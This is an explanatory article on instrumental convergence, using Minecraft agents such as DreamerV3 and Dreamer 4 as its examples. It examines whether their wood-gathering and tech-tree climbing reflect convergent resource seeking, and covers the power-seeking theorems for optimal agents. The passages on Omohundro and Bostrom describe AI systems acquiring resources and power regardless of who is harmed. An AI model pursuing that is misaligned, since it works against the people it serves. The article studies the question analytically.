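# Why AI agents in Minecraft gather resources and climb the tech tree

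## Instrumental goals and how AI agents play Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players break a world of blocks into materials and make things out of them. The Swedish company Mojang Studios released it in 2011, and it has since sold over 425 million copies, more than any other video game. AI researchers use it to test agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions over many steps to get something done. Agents from different projects do many of the same things. They chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe, dig stone with it, make a stone pickaxe, look for iron and, if they succeed, eventually get diamonds. The game's tech tree is the order in which tools and materials unlock one another.

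According to a well-known argument in AI safety, agents with quite different goals will tend to seek the same resources, because resources help with almost any goal. Chopping wood in Minecraft seems to fit this prediction exactly, but it may be a small example or only look like one, depending on why the agents do it.

### Final goals and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Someone saving for a house and someone saving for a trip around the world have different final goals, but both want money, as do most other people with plans. Money is therefore a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that serves a wide range of final goals.

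The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this idea to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is a drive to acquire resources. In a conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. Space, time, matter and energy would all help it play, so a carelessly designed robot would try to get more of them, regardless of who got hurt.

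The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis says that some things raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes resources and better technology, which in the simplest sense means a more efficient way of turning inputs into valued outputs. In Minecraft, a stone pickaxe fits that description. Bostrom also noted that getting technology and resources takes time or effort, so an agent that can't easily get or use more of them may do better without them. This condition matters in a game with a time limit.

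The instrumental convergence thesis doesn't assume that agents have a special urge to collect resources. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates this with airline passengers. Everyone on a plane has a ticket, but nobody needs a built-in love of buying tickets to get one. They bought tickets because they expected them to get them where they wanted to go. Similarly, an agent could gather wood in every game without valuing wood itself, and it would stop once wood no longer helped it reach its goal.

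Whether a strategy counts as convergent also depends on how narrowly it is described. The strategy has to beat the alternatives for most goals, not just beat doing nothing. Arbital suggests, as an admittedly arbitrary threshold, that the best available plans for at least 90% of a broad set of possible goals should involve the strategy. "Acquire resources" might meet that threshold. "Acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes", the entry's own example of a narrower strategy, is much less likely to, because some other method may well be better. Minecraft agents test the narrow kind of claim, and the broad claim could be true even if the narrow one failed.

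The broad claim also has critics. In a draft paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the thesis. Gallow concluded that if an agent's desires are picked at random, one should not give better than even odds that its choices will promote resource acquisition. One reply is that the draft's models contain no action that works like acquiring resources, which is done to be better placed later. Minecraft does contain such actions. For example, a pickaxe made in the first few minutes stays useful until it breaks. This makes the game a reasonable place to look for instrumental convergence, though also one that favors the thesis.

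### The rules of survival mode

The agents mostly play in survival mode, or something close to it. The game generates a new landscape for each world, with trees, hills, caves, water and animals. According to Apple's tips for beginners, the player starts with nothing in hand and must punch trees to get wood. Breaking a block usually drops an item, which the player can pick up and keep in an inventory with a limited number of slots.

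Crafting turns items into other items according to fixed recipes. Together the recipes form a recipe graph, a network of which items, tools and stations each item requires. A log becomes planks, and planks become sticks. Four planks make a crafting table, and most other recipes require one, as wiki.ronlab.site's *Survival*, a copy of a page from a wiki that players maintain, explains. A furnace turns ore into metal. Every pickaxe takes two sticks and three units of one material, according to the Minecraft Wiki, and the material determines what the pickaxe can mine. The consequence of using too weak a pickaxe is harsh: the block breaks and the player gets no ore. wiki.ronlab.site's *Tiers* gives the levels, of which these four matter most:

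| Pickaxe | Material | Blocks it can mine before breaking | What it newly makes obtainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | Planks | 59 | Stone |
| Stone | Cobblestone | 131 | Iron, copper and lapis lazuli ore |
| Iron | Iron ingots | 250 | Diamond, gold, redstone and emerald ore |
| Diamond | Diamonds | 1,561 | Obsidian and ancient debris |

A better tool lets a player mine new materials and mine old ones faster. An iron pickaxe, for example, has three times the mining efficiency of a wooden one. Tools also wear out, so even a player who already owns a good one has some reason to keep spare material.

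Players can sometimes skip steps in the tech tree. Chests in villages and old mineshafts sometimes hold iron pickaxes, and villagers sell some tools for emeralds. A player who finds an iron pickaxe in a chest can mine diamonds without ever chopping down a tree.

In survival mode, the player also has to stay alive. Falls, lava, drowning and hunger all reduce health. Monsters appear in the dark, and a full day and night last only 20 minutes. A player who dies returns to a starting point and normally drops everything, with five minutes to get back to the items before they vanish. Minecraft's official guide *How to Survive Your First Day* recommends collecting 20 blocks of wood and building a crafting table before night falls. Some collecting therefore helps the player survive, and staying alive helps with most things a player might want to do. The "peaceful" difficulty setting removes monsters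 and hunger, so players have much less reason to collect resources for survival.

Minecraft has no set goal, according to its official website, and newcomers can build, explore or concentrate on surviving. Players can kill a dragon, but this is optional and play continues afterwards. The lack of a set goal is the main reason the game is useful here, because researchers can give agents very different goals under the same rules. The game is not perfectly neutral, though. Its optional achievements include making a first pickaxe and then a better one, so a player can climb the tech tree simply by following them. In creative mode, almost every item is free and unlimited, so a player who wants to build a castle has no reason to mine anything, even though the final goal is the same as in survival mode.

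### How the agents see and act

Some agents play as a person does, seeing the picture on the screen and responding with key presses and mouse movements. Getting one log this way takes many correct actions in a row: walking up to a tree, aiming at the trunk, holding the mouse button down until the block breaks, and stepping onto the log that drops. Crafting means opening a menu and dragging items into the right squares. Research versions of the game often make play easier by giving agents extra information or simpler actions. *MineEvolve* (2026), which describes a system that learns from its own failed and successful attempts, gives its agents the picture plus structured data about their situation, and its available actions include crafting and inventory control.

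Other agents play through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library that lets programs control a Minecraft player. The program joins the game like any other player but needs no screen. It reads the nearby blocks and the inventory as data, and it calls functions to walk, dig or craft. A few lines of code can replace hundreds of small movements, so these agents can collect a log in far fewer steps than agents that must choose each movement.

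Minecraft agents differ in how they were trained. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. In Minecraft this is often an item reward, given when a listed item enters the agent's inventory. Behavioral cloning needs no reward. Researchers train a model to predict the actions that people took in recorded play, and the model then plays by producing the actions it predicts. Both methods can produce a policy, which maps observations to actions. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so the same trained model can chop wood in one game and look for water in the next without retraining.

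Several families of agent come out of these ingredients:

- Dreamer, from Google DeepMind, learns by reinforcement learning from item rewards, with no human play to copy.
- VPT, short for Video PreTraining, is an OpenAI model that learned keyboard-and-mouse control from a large collection of videos of people playing.
- STEVE-1 is a goal-conditioned policy built on VPT that follows short instructions given as text or images.
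- DEPS and JARVIS-1 use a language model to break a task into steps and leave the movements to a separate controller, which in *MineEvolve*'s comparison was STEVE-1 for both.
- Voyager uses a language model to write Mineflayer programs, keeps the ones that work, and has an automatic curriculum, a component that chooses the agent's next task while it plays.

### Three explanations of collecting

There are at least three reasons why an agent from any of these families might walk to the nearest tree at the start of a new game.

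An agent may collect wood because its reward or prompt directly specifies it. In this case, called requested collecting, the wood is part of the final goal. If an agent earns a point for its first log, the fact that it collects wood is no evidence that wood is useful for other goals. A milder version of this problem affects whole sets of tasks. The 70 tasks on which *MineEvolve* compares agents come from a tech-tree benchmark, in groups such as Wooden, Stone, Iron and Diamond. Wood is instrumental in many of these tasks, but we would expect them to share early steps because their final goals all come from the same tech tree.

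An agent may also collect items out of habit, even when the items don't help with its current goal. People who play Minecraft nearly always start by collecting wood, so a model that has learned to predict people will tend to do so too, whatever its goal. Reinforcement learning can produce the same habit if collecting wood was rewarded throughout training.

The collecting may instead be goal-directed, which means it changes when the goal, the agent's inventory or the recipes change. The instrumental convergence thesis is about this kind of collecting.

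The three look identical in a single game. Researchers who study animal learning had the same problem with rats and solved it with the devaluation test. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, while another kind arrived whether they pressed or not. They then made some rats ill after eating the lever's food and others ill after eating the free food. When the rats were given the lever again, now producing no food, those that had become ill after eating the lever's food pressed less. Since pressing produced nothing, they could not have learned during the test that it led to food they disliked. They must have combined their memory of what the lever used to produce with their new dislike of that food. Adams reported the next year that after much longer training, rats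 kept pressing even after the food had been devalued, which indicates a habit.

The same logic applies to Minecraft, and it doesn't require assuming that a program has anything like a rat's appetites. The experimenter changes one thing that affects an item's value and, without training the agent further, observes whether its collecting changes.

| Explanation | The new goal needs no items | The item is already in the inventory | The recipe changes |
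|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | Collecting stops if the new prompt or reward leaves the items out | Depends on the wording: a request to have ten logs is met, a request to collect ten is not | The agent still collects whatever the request lists |
| Habitual | Collecting continues | Collecting continues | The agent still collects the old ingredients |
| Goal-directed | Collecting stops, apart from what survival requires | The agent skips the steps that the item makes unnecessary | The agent switches to the new ingredients once it has information about the change |

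These predictions are hard to test cleanly. An agent trained on one fixed reward has no input for a new goal, so the experimenter can make only the other two changes. An agent that keeps digging for iron when it already has an iron pickaxe may be acting from habit or preparing for the pickaxe to break. In Bostrom's extreme example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could still use unlimited extra resources to check its count, if it gave up nothing to get them. And an agent that sticks to an old recipe may not know that the recipe has changed, just as a rat that had never fallen ill would have no reason to stop pressing the lever.

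If an agent gathers wood for a pickaxe and stops when someone hands it the pickaxe, then wood was an instrumental goal for that task, but not necessarily a convergent one. To show that it is convergent, researchers would have to vary the final goal widely, including goals that aren't items, and find that the agent still gathers wood most of the time because wood helps it reach those goals.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same agent. A language model might plan to collect wood only when the task needs it, while the controller that carries out the plan, trained on human play, punches trees whenever one comes into view. The controller's habit can itself be traced to instrumental goals, since the people in the training videos usually wanted the wood for something. Arbital notes a similar mixture in humans, who can work out when a fact would be useful but are also curious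 because evolution gave them a separate drive.

The software around an agent can also encourage collecting. *MineEvolve* computes a progress score from movement, changes in the inventory and progress on the task itself. If the score is too low and the current step is unfinished, the system treats the agent as stuck and repairs the plan. Picking up an item raises the score even if the item isn't useful for the task. The score is not a reward, and its effect on collecting may be slight. But an agent like this can have several influences that lead it to collect items: its final goal is a requested item, its planner works out the ingredients, its controller learned habits from human play, and its monitor counts a fuller inventory as progress.

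## Which goals need wood and tools under the crafting rules

Minecraft's rules make some collecting necessary for any agent. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe or something stronger, so every agent that mines one must first get such a pickaxe, whether it was trained on rewards, videos or text. Before crediting an agent with choosing to collect wood, we should know which goals require it. The crafting recipes largely determine this, as well as how much wood is enough.

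### The recipe graph

The recipe graph has two kinds of node. An item is an "any of these" node because a player needs only one way of getting it. For example, a player can smelt an iron ingot or find one in a chest. Each way of getting an item is an "all of these" node because every requirement must be met. Smelting the ingot requires raw iron, fuel and a furnace.

Write N(x) for the set of things a player must get on every possible route to x. Two rules then define it:

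$$N(\text{item}) = \{\text{item}\} \cup \bigcap_{\text{ways}} N(\text{way}) \qquad\qquad N(\text{way}) = \bigcup_{\text{inputs}} N(\text{input})$$

Each way of getting an item requires everything needed to get all of its inputs. The item itself requires only what all of those ways have in common, so adding a new way to the game can shorten the item's list of requirements but never lengthen it.

Working backwards with these rules can loop, because cobblestone requires a pickaxe and one kind of pickaxe requires cobblestone. A forward calculation avoids this. It starts with everything a player can get with bare hands, adds each item the player can now get in at least one way, and repeats until nothing new appears. A second run does the same with logs removed from the game. If the goal appears in the first run but not the second, every way of getting it requires logs.

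Without logs, a player can't make planks, sticks or a crafting table, leaving aside chests, villages and other lucky finds. That rules out every pickaxe, and therefore stone and all the metals. The player can still get dirt, sand, seeds, flowers, wool and raw meat.

Quantities have to be worked out separately. Crafting uses up ingredients, so the amounts needed for each recipe are added together. Tools and stations last, at least for a while, so one of each is usually enough. Some recipes produce several items at once, so the number of crafts should be rounded up only after all the amounts have been added.

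### A diamond pickaxe, worked backwards

A log makes four planks, and two planks make four sticks. The remaining steps, starting from empty hands and with no lucky finds, are these:

| Product | Used up | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 4 planks | Nothing |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | Crafting table |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | Crafting table, and the wooden pickaxe to mine the stone |
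| Furnace | 8 cobblestone | Crafting table, and the wooden pickaxe again |
| 3 iron ingots | 3 raw iron, 1 coal | Furnace, and the stone pickaxe to mine the ore |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | Crafting table |
| Diamond pickaxe | 3 diamonds, 2 sticks | Crafting table, and the iron pickaxe to mine the diamonds |

The stone pickaxe and the furnace together take 11 cobblestone. The four pickaxes take eight sticks, which is four planks. Add four planks for the crafting table and three for the wooden pickaxe, and the total is 11 planks, or three logs with a plank left over. (Anyone who makes a fresh batch of sticks for each pickaxe and throws away the spares will use 15 planks and need a fourth log.)

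Three logs are enough if the player finds coal. One piece smelts eight items, according to the Minecraft Wiki, and the player needs only three ingots. Without coal, the player can burn planks. Four planks smelt six items, according to 1337wiki, so three ingots take two planks. This raises the total to 13 planks, which requires a fourth log. Burning the plank left over from three logs and the old wooden pickaxe instead would smelt only two and a half items, not the three needed.

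A diamond pickaxe, then, needs few materials, but getting one takes a long time. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) measured proficient human players in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the OpenAI work that later rewarded an agent for obtaining items along much the same chain. The players took a median of about 50 seconds to make a crafting table and 2.3 minutes to reach stone tools, but more than 20 minutes to reach diamond tools. Much of that time goes on finding materials, including the three diamonds in the recipe.

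### Other routes to the same item

With lucky finds back in the graph, a player doesn't strictly need logs, even for a diamond pickaxe. According to the Minecraft Wiki, a toolsmith's chest in a village has a 41.2% chance of holding an iron pickaxe. Villages often have a crafting table too, and VGKAMI points out that dead bushes drop sticks. A player who starts near a village and finds all of these can mine three diamonds with the iron pickaxe, break a dead bush or two for sticks, and craft a diamond pickaxe without collecting any logs.

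Some players can skip the mining as well. Chests in villages, temples and shipwrecks sometimes contain diamonds, according to PC Gamer's *Everything you need to know about diamonds in Minecraft*. In the Java edition, a toolsmith villager at the highest level always sells an enchanted diamond pickaxe, for 18 to 35 emeralds. The amount of wood needed to buy one depends on how the player earns the emeralds. Farmers pay one emerald for 20 wheat, which involves no trees. Fletchers pay one for 32 sticks, which take four logs to make. A player who sold only sticks would therefore need at least 72 logs to buy the pickaxe, while three logs can supply the wood for crafting a diamond pickaxe.

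An agent that receives a pickaxe from a teammate needs no wood itself, although someone on the team probably did. Sharing equipment also reduces the materials a team needs. If two players each want a diamond pickaxe and share a table, furnace and earlier tools, they need four logs between them instead of six. They also need 11 cobblestone and three iron ingots in total, the same as one player working alone.

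Whether a goal needs wood therefore depends on the world and the permitted routes. The instrumental convergence thesis also doesn't require wood to be strictly necessary, only part of the best plan. Going to the nearest tree is usually a better plan than walking what may be a long way to a chest with a 41.2% chance of holding the needed item, though it may not be when a village is in view.

### Ten goals, and then ten others

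To see how many goals need wood, we can consider ten that a player might have in a new world: reach a hill, find a cave, swim, dig up dirt, gather seeds, and make a bed, a boat, bread, an iron sword and a Nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game). We assume the player starts with empty hands, uses coal for fuel, follows the Java edition's recipes and finds no villages or chests.

| Goal | What it takes | Logs |
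|---|---|---|
| Reach a hill, find a cave, swim, dig dirt, gather seeds | Legs and bare hands | 0 each |
| Bread | 3 wheat, a crafting table, and a hoe to grow the wheat | 2 |
| Bed | 3 wool, 3 planks, a crafting table | 2 |
| Boat | 5 planks, a crafting table | 3 |
| Iron sword | 2 iron ingots, 1 stick, and the tools and stations for iron | 3 |
| Nether portal | At least 10 obsidian, flint and steel | 3 |

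Five of the ten goals need logs. Bread is the only one of these with no wood in it, but its recipe needs three wheat in a row, which don't fit the small crafting grid that players carry. The player therefore needs a crafting table, which is made from planks. With a village wheat field nearby, the player could skip the hoe and need only one log.

A player can build a Nether portal in two ways, and both require three logs. The first is to mine obsidian with a diamond pickaxe, which requires the whole chain above. The second is to carry lava in an iron bucket and harden it with water in the right places. This avoids the diamonds but still requires iron, which takes a furnace and two pickaxes to get.

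Five of the ten goals need logs, well short of the 90% that Arbital suggests for calling a strategy convergent. But the choice of goals is arbitrary, and changing it changes the result even though the recipes stay the same. If the first five were replaced with a chest, a fence, a stone axe, a bucket and a bow, all ten would need logs. If the other five were instead replaced with picking a flower, climbing a mountain, reaching the sea, standing in the rain and punching a zombie, none would.

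Wood sometimes helps with goals that don't require it, which gives the convergent claim some support. A boat, for example, gets a player across water faster than swimming. But for someone who wants only a few blocks of dirt, chopping wood takes more time than it saves. Breaking a block of dirt by hand takes about three-quarters of a second, and a wooden shovel saves a bit under half of that. The shovel breaks after 59 blocks, so it saves roughly 20 seconds in total, while a good player needs about 50 seconds to make the crafting table alone. A stone shovel is faster and lasts longer, so a big enough digging job could justify the time spent making one. This is a small example of Bostrom's condition about the effort needed to get a technology.

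### A real list of goals

Made-up lists are easy to rig, so it is worth looking at one that researchers built for other purposes. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, assembled thousands of Minecraft tasks for training and testing agents. Of these, 1,581 are "programmatic", meaning that the software can check success automatically, and they come in four categories:

- Survival tasks ask the agent to stay alive for a set time.
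- Harvest tasks ask for materials and objects, from milk to obsidian.
- Tech-tree tasks ask it to craft and use tools of various levels.
- Combat tasks ask it to fight particular creatures.

Another 1,560 "creative" tasks have no simple test of success. Examples include "Race by riding a pig" and building a haunted house with a zombie inside. The researchers wrote 216 of them, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and got 302 from the language model GPT-3.

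MineDojo tasks are an imperfect measure of how often wood is useful, because each one specifies starting conditions as well as a goal, including what the agent already holds. The team generated the harvest tasks by combining target items with starting inventories and types of world, then removing impossible combinations. In one task, the agent has to collect wool and starts with shears and a sheep nearby, so it needs no wood. An agent that has to make the shears itself needs two iron ingots, and therefore a crafting table, a furnace, two pickaxes and three logs. Even then, shears are optional, because a sheep also drops wool when a player kills it.

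Whether a *MineDojo* task requires gathering wood depends partly on the agent's starting equipment. One combat task provides a diamond sword, a shield and a full suit of diamond armor, so the agent doesn't have to climb the tech tree to get them. A tech-tree task asks for a wooden sword from bare hands, which makes the need for wood obvious from the prompt. The list can include the same monster or the same amount of wool several times with different equipment, and each version counts as a separate task. The percentage of *MineDojo* goals that need wood would therefore partly measure how often the designers chose to supply the tools.

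The share of goals that need tools also depends on the mix of task categories. *MineLand* (2024) is a simulator for large groups of Minecraft agents. Its programmatic tasks, modeled on MineDojo's, consist of 1,361 harvest, 861 tech-tree, 2,232 combat and 45 survival tasks. Only the tech-tree tasks, 19% of the total, require tools by definition. Combat tasks make up half. Players can kill many creatures with their fists, so a count of tasks that strictly need tools would exclude many combat tasks, but a count of tasks in which a sword improves the odds would include nearly all those that don't already supply one. The choice between these counts could change the share by tens of percentage points.

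More recently, *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) deliberately shifted a task list in the other direction, to test general reasoning rather than knowledge of Minecraft. A language model examined 3,382 Minecraft tasks and removed those that depended mainly on the game's peculiar rules, which left 1,497. The filter was meant to exclude arbitrary crafting recipes, among other things, and these recipes are why so many goals need wood. This suits the paper's purpose, but a survey of the remaining tasks would probably find less need for the tech tree than a survey of the original ones, again with no change to the game.

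MineExplorer also separates what a task requires from what an agent manages to do. The benchmark links small tasks into chains and leaves some prerequisites out of the instructions. It finds every prerequisite of each step by following the links back, which is the backward calculation above without the "any of these" nodes. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the comparison, completed 78% of the single-step tasks but only 24% of the chains. An agent that fails to collect the wood its goal requires may not have recognized that it needed wood.

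### Power as average value over many rewards

One could also average over all possible goals instead of picking ten or three thousand. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) does this for Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of decision-making. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. A reward function R assigns a number to every state and represents the final goal. The optimal value V* of a state is the total reward that the best possible policy can expect from there, with later rewards shrunk by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 for a patient agent.

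The paper defines the power of a state s, for a probability distribution D over reward functions, as

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

This is average optimal value with two corrections. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't change. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

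For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever receives that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can either stay put or move to one other state and remain there can choose the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With n such options, its power is n/(n+1). Each new option adds less power than the one before, with the second adding 1/6 and the tenth adding 1/110.

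A player with an iron pickaxe can discard it and be roughly where a player without one is, and can also do many things that the other player can't. The paper's theorems formalize a version of this intuition. When one set of options contains a copy of another, the larger set is at least as good for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

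This implies less about the recipe graph than it seems to, however, because the clearest results concern irreversible choices. On an island with a single tree that can't grow back, burning its logs would rule out every tool forever. For most reward functions, a patient, optimal agent would avoid that, provided the two sets of futures match up in the way the theorems require. The same reasoning favors staying alive if death ends the game. But an ordinary Minecraft world has trees nearly everywhere, so a player who walks past one gives up no options.

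One of the paper's smaller results also supports this. If two states can each reach the other in a single step, their power differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards, which is almost nothing for a patient agent. Getting a log takes more than one step, so the bound doesn't apply directly, but it suggests that holding a log gives a patient agent little more power than standing beside a tree. The theorems describe an agent that preserves its access to resources better than one that stockpiles them. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents accumulate resources.

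The results come with other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges:

- They describe optimal policies, and no Minecraft agent plays optimally or sees the whole state of the world.
- They say more about where patient agents end up than about how they get there. The paper includes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, and a long trip for iron could be one too.
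- Counting shuffled rewards treats them all alike, while people who write goals have strong preferences among them.

The last of these raises the same problem as the ten goals. In Minecraft, a "state" would include the position of every block, so a typical random reward function would favor one meaningless arrangement of blocks over another. A player with tools can produce far more of these arrangements, so tools would look useful for nearly every such goal. Hardly any shuffled reward function resembles a goal like "swim" or "find a cave". We therefore can't infer from the theorem's "most" what share of the goals people actually give to agents need a pickaxe. Philosophers have also questioned how well the theorems apply to real agents.

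### How much is enough

None of the ten goals in the table takes more than three logs. The five that need wood take 13 logs in total if each is pursued separately. A player who wants all five can do it with five logs by reusing the crafting table and pickaxes, making the hoe out of stone, and using the bucket method for the portal. More goals require more wood, but the amount grows much more slowly than the number of goals because most of the wood goes into things the player needs only once.

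Making a single diamond pickaxe requires at least three logs. A fourth is useful if there is no coal, and a few more are worth gathering because tools wear out and a long tunnel can use up several pickaxes before the player finds diamonds. A three-hundredth log doesn't help with this goal, and it may take up space the player needs. A player has 36 inventory slots, and a dropped item stays on the ground if there is no room for it. A player carrying an iron pickaxe and 35 full stacks of logs (2,240 in all) can break diamond ore but can't pick up the diamond without throwing some wood away.

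Some goals require a lot of wood. A large wooden castle takes thousands of blocks, and a player who wants to survive indefinitely will keep wearing out tools. The goal of owning as many logs as possible has no upper limit, but in that case the logs are the final goal. For most items in the recipe graph, the required amount is small, so an agent that collects only because of the recipes should stop collecting soon after reaching it.

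## Agents rewarded for items, for the last item only, or for novelty

Researchers worked out the recipes for the best-known reinforcement learning agents in Minecraft and rewarded them for obtaining the items needed to reach a diamond. The agents were therefore directly rewarded for much of what they collect. But the reward lists leave out some items, and some training runs gave no reward for any item before the last. An agent that gathers wood without being rewarded for it may have learned that wood is useful.

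### DreamerV3: one point per milestone

From 2019 to 2021, researchers held competitions to build a program that could mine a diamond in Minecraft, and they supplied recordings of expert play to help. DreamerV3 later did it without any recordings, as Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). It learns in a cycle:

1. The agent plays, and the system stores what happened. A neural network called the world model compresses each observation into a short code. It learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game continues, given the agent's action.
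2. The agent practices inside the world model, starting from stored moments. A second network, the actor, picks actions, and the world model predicts their results for 16 steps at a time. The game runs at 20 steps a second, so each imagined stretch lasts less than a second.
3. A third network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow after the imagined stretch ends.
4. Training shifts the actor towards actions that turned out better than the critic expected. A small bonus for randomness keeps it trying new things.

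All the imagining happens during training. In the real game, the actor responds to the current situation without looking ahead.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the rewards. The agent earns one point the first time in each game that it obtains each of 12 milestone items: logs, planks, sticks, cobblestone, iron ore, iron ingots, the crafting table, the furnace, the wooden, stone and iron pickaxes and, last of all, the diamond. It also loses a hundredth of a point for each heart of health lost and gets it back when the heart returns. A game ends after 30 minutes or when the agent dies, so staying alive matters mainly because it gives the agent time to reach more milestones.

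The team also made the game easier. Crafting takes a single action instead of a series of mouse movements. Blocks break faster, because an agent that picks its actions partly at random would almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps in a row. The agent also receives its inventory as numbers, along with the highest count it has reached for each item, so it can tell which milestones it has passed. The team also fixed a flaw that could leave an agent with no reward for finding a diamond, because the research version of the game used to end as soon as the diamond ore broke, often before the diamond reached the inventory.

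All ten DreamerV3 training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Three other algorithms trained with the same rewards never found any, although some got as far as an iron pickaxe. By the end of training, DreamerV3 averaged about nine of the 12 points, but it obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of games. Hafner told Scientific American (2025) that Dreamer needs around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, while expert players take 20 to 30 minutes.

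### What the points leave out

DreamerV3 earns a point for the first log it collects but none for later ones. Hafner and colleagues note that the agent therefore has to learn to collect some items several times to reach the next milestone. The shortest ordinary route to a diamond takes three logs, 11 cobblestone and three raw iron, and the agent earns points for only three of those 17 pieces. Coal, the usual furnace fuel, earns no points.

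The other 14 pieces are the best evidence of learned instrumental structure in this experiment. An extra log is worth nothing to the agent except as part of something else, and an agent that never learned this would stop at its first few points. What it learned probably doesn't reach very far ahead, though. The actor tries to maximize the discounted return

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}$$

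where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is 0.997. Each step of delay makes a reward 0.3% less valuable, and at 20 steps a second this adds up quickly. The table shows what one point is worth to an agent that has to wait for it. It includes Dreamer 4 and VPT, which also run at 20 steps a second.

| Delay | DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 (γ = 0.997) | VPT (γ = 0.999) |
|---|---|---|
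| 10 seconds | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 1 minute | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 5 minutes | 0.00000001 | 0.002 |
| 10 minutes | Practically zero | 0.000006 |

DreamerV3 therefore chops its first tree for an immediate point, and perhaps a second for the crafting table it will make a few seconds later. It can't be doing so for a diamond 20 minutes away. The milestones divide the route to the diamond into short tasks, and the researchers who chose them had already done the long-range planning.

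It is also hard to tell whether the unrewarded collecting is goal-directed or a habit that training built up because it used to lead to reward. DreamerV3 has one fixed reward, so nobody can simply tell it that diamonds no longer count. Its inputs include its inventory, so it could learn to stop when it has enough. Leftover logs would be a better check than leftover cobblestone, because players rarely get logs by accident, while tunnelling in search of iron produces a lot of cobblestone.

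Another possible test uses the world model, which learns how the game responds to actions. Most of what it learns doesn't depend on the reward. In experiments on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer's performance relied mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and less on learning to predict rewards. Researchers could keep the world model, replace the reward with one for, say, reaching the sea, and train a new actor entirely on the model's predictions. If the new actor still gathered wood, something other than the old reward would have to explain it. The test would be imperfect, because a world model trained on diamond hunting may have learned little about the sea.

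### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that never played the real game during training. Its world model learned from 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had recorded from paid players. The agent first learned to imitate parts of these recordings, then practiced inside the world model. The aim was to show that an agent can learn a long task without trial and error in the real environment, which would be useful for robots that might break things.

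Dreamer 4's reward covers more steps than DreamerV3's. The team defined 20 tasks and used the events logged in the recordings to mark when a player had completed one. Some tasks are to obtain items, such as logs and iron ingots. Others are to place a crafting table, open a furnace and use each kind of pickaxe. DreamerV3 had to discover for itself that a crafting table must be placed and used, but Dreamer 4 gets a reward for placing one.

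In tests in the real game, Dreamer 4 also received a fixed list of prompts, starting with ten logs, 20 planks and a crafting table and ending with an unlimited number of diamonds. Ten logs is over three times the minimum, partly because the list includes three crafting tables, one at each stage, so that the agent doesn't have to carry the first one or walk back to it. The cobblestone prompts add up to 11, exactly what the recipes require. The list doesn't include coal, so the agent has to burn wood or pick up coal unprompted.

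Hafner and colleagues ran 1,000 hour-long games with each of several versions of the agent. Three of these versions use the same kind of world model, and comparing them shows how much of the collecting depended on being told what to collect. The figures are the percentage of games in which the agent got each item:

| Item | Imitation without prompts | Imitation with prompts | Prompts plus practice in the world model (Dreamer 4) |
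|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 92.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Even without prompts, the agent got a log in nearly every game. This looks like habit, which the training encouraged by having the agent imitate only the stretches of play in which someone completed one of the 20 tasks. Getting further depended heavily on the prompts, which more than doubled the success rate for stone pickaxes and raised it for iron pickaxes from one game in 1,000 to about one in six. Practice with rewards then helped most with the hardest items.

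Dreamer 4's 0.7% for diamonds isn't directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%. Dreamer 4 had twice as long per game, but it had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard and drag items around the crafting menus. It is weaker evidence than DreamerV3 about why agents collect resources, because it was more capable partly as a result of its designers specifying more of the steps.

### VPT: a reward table built backwards

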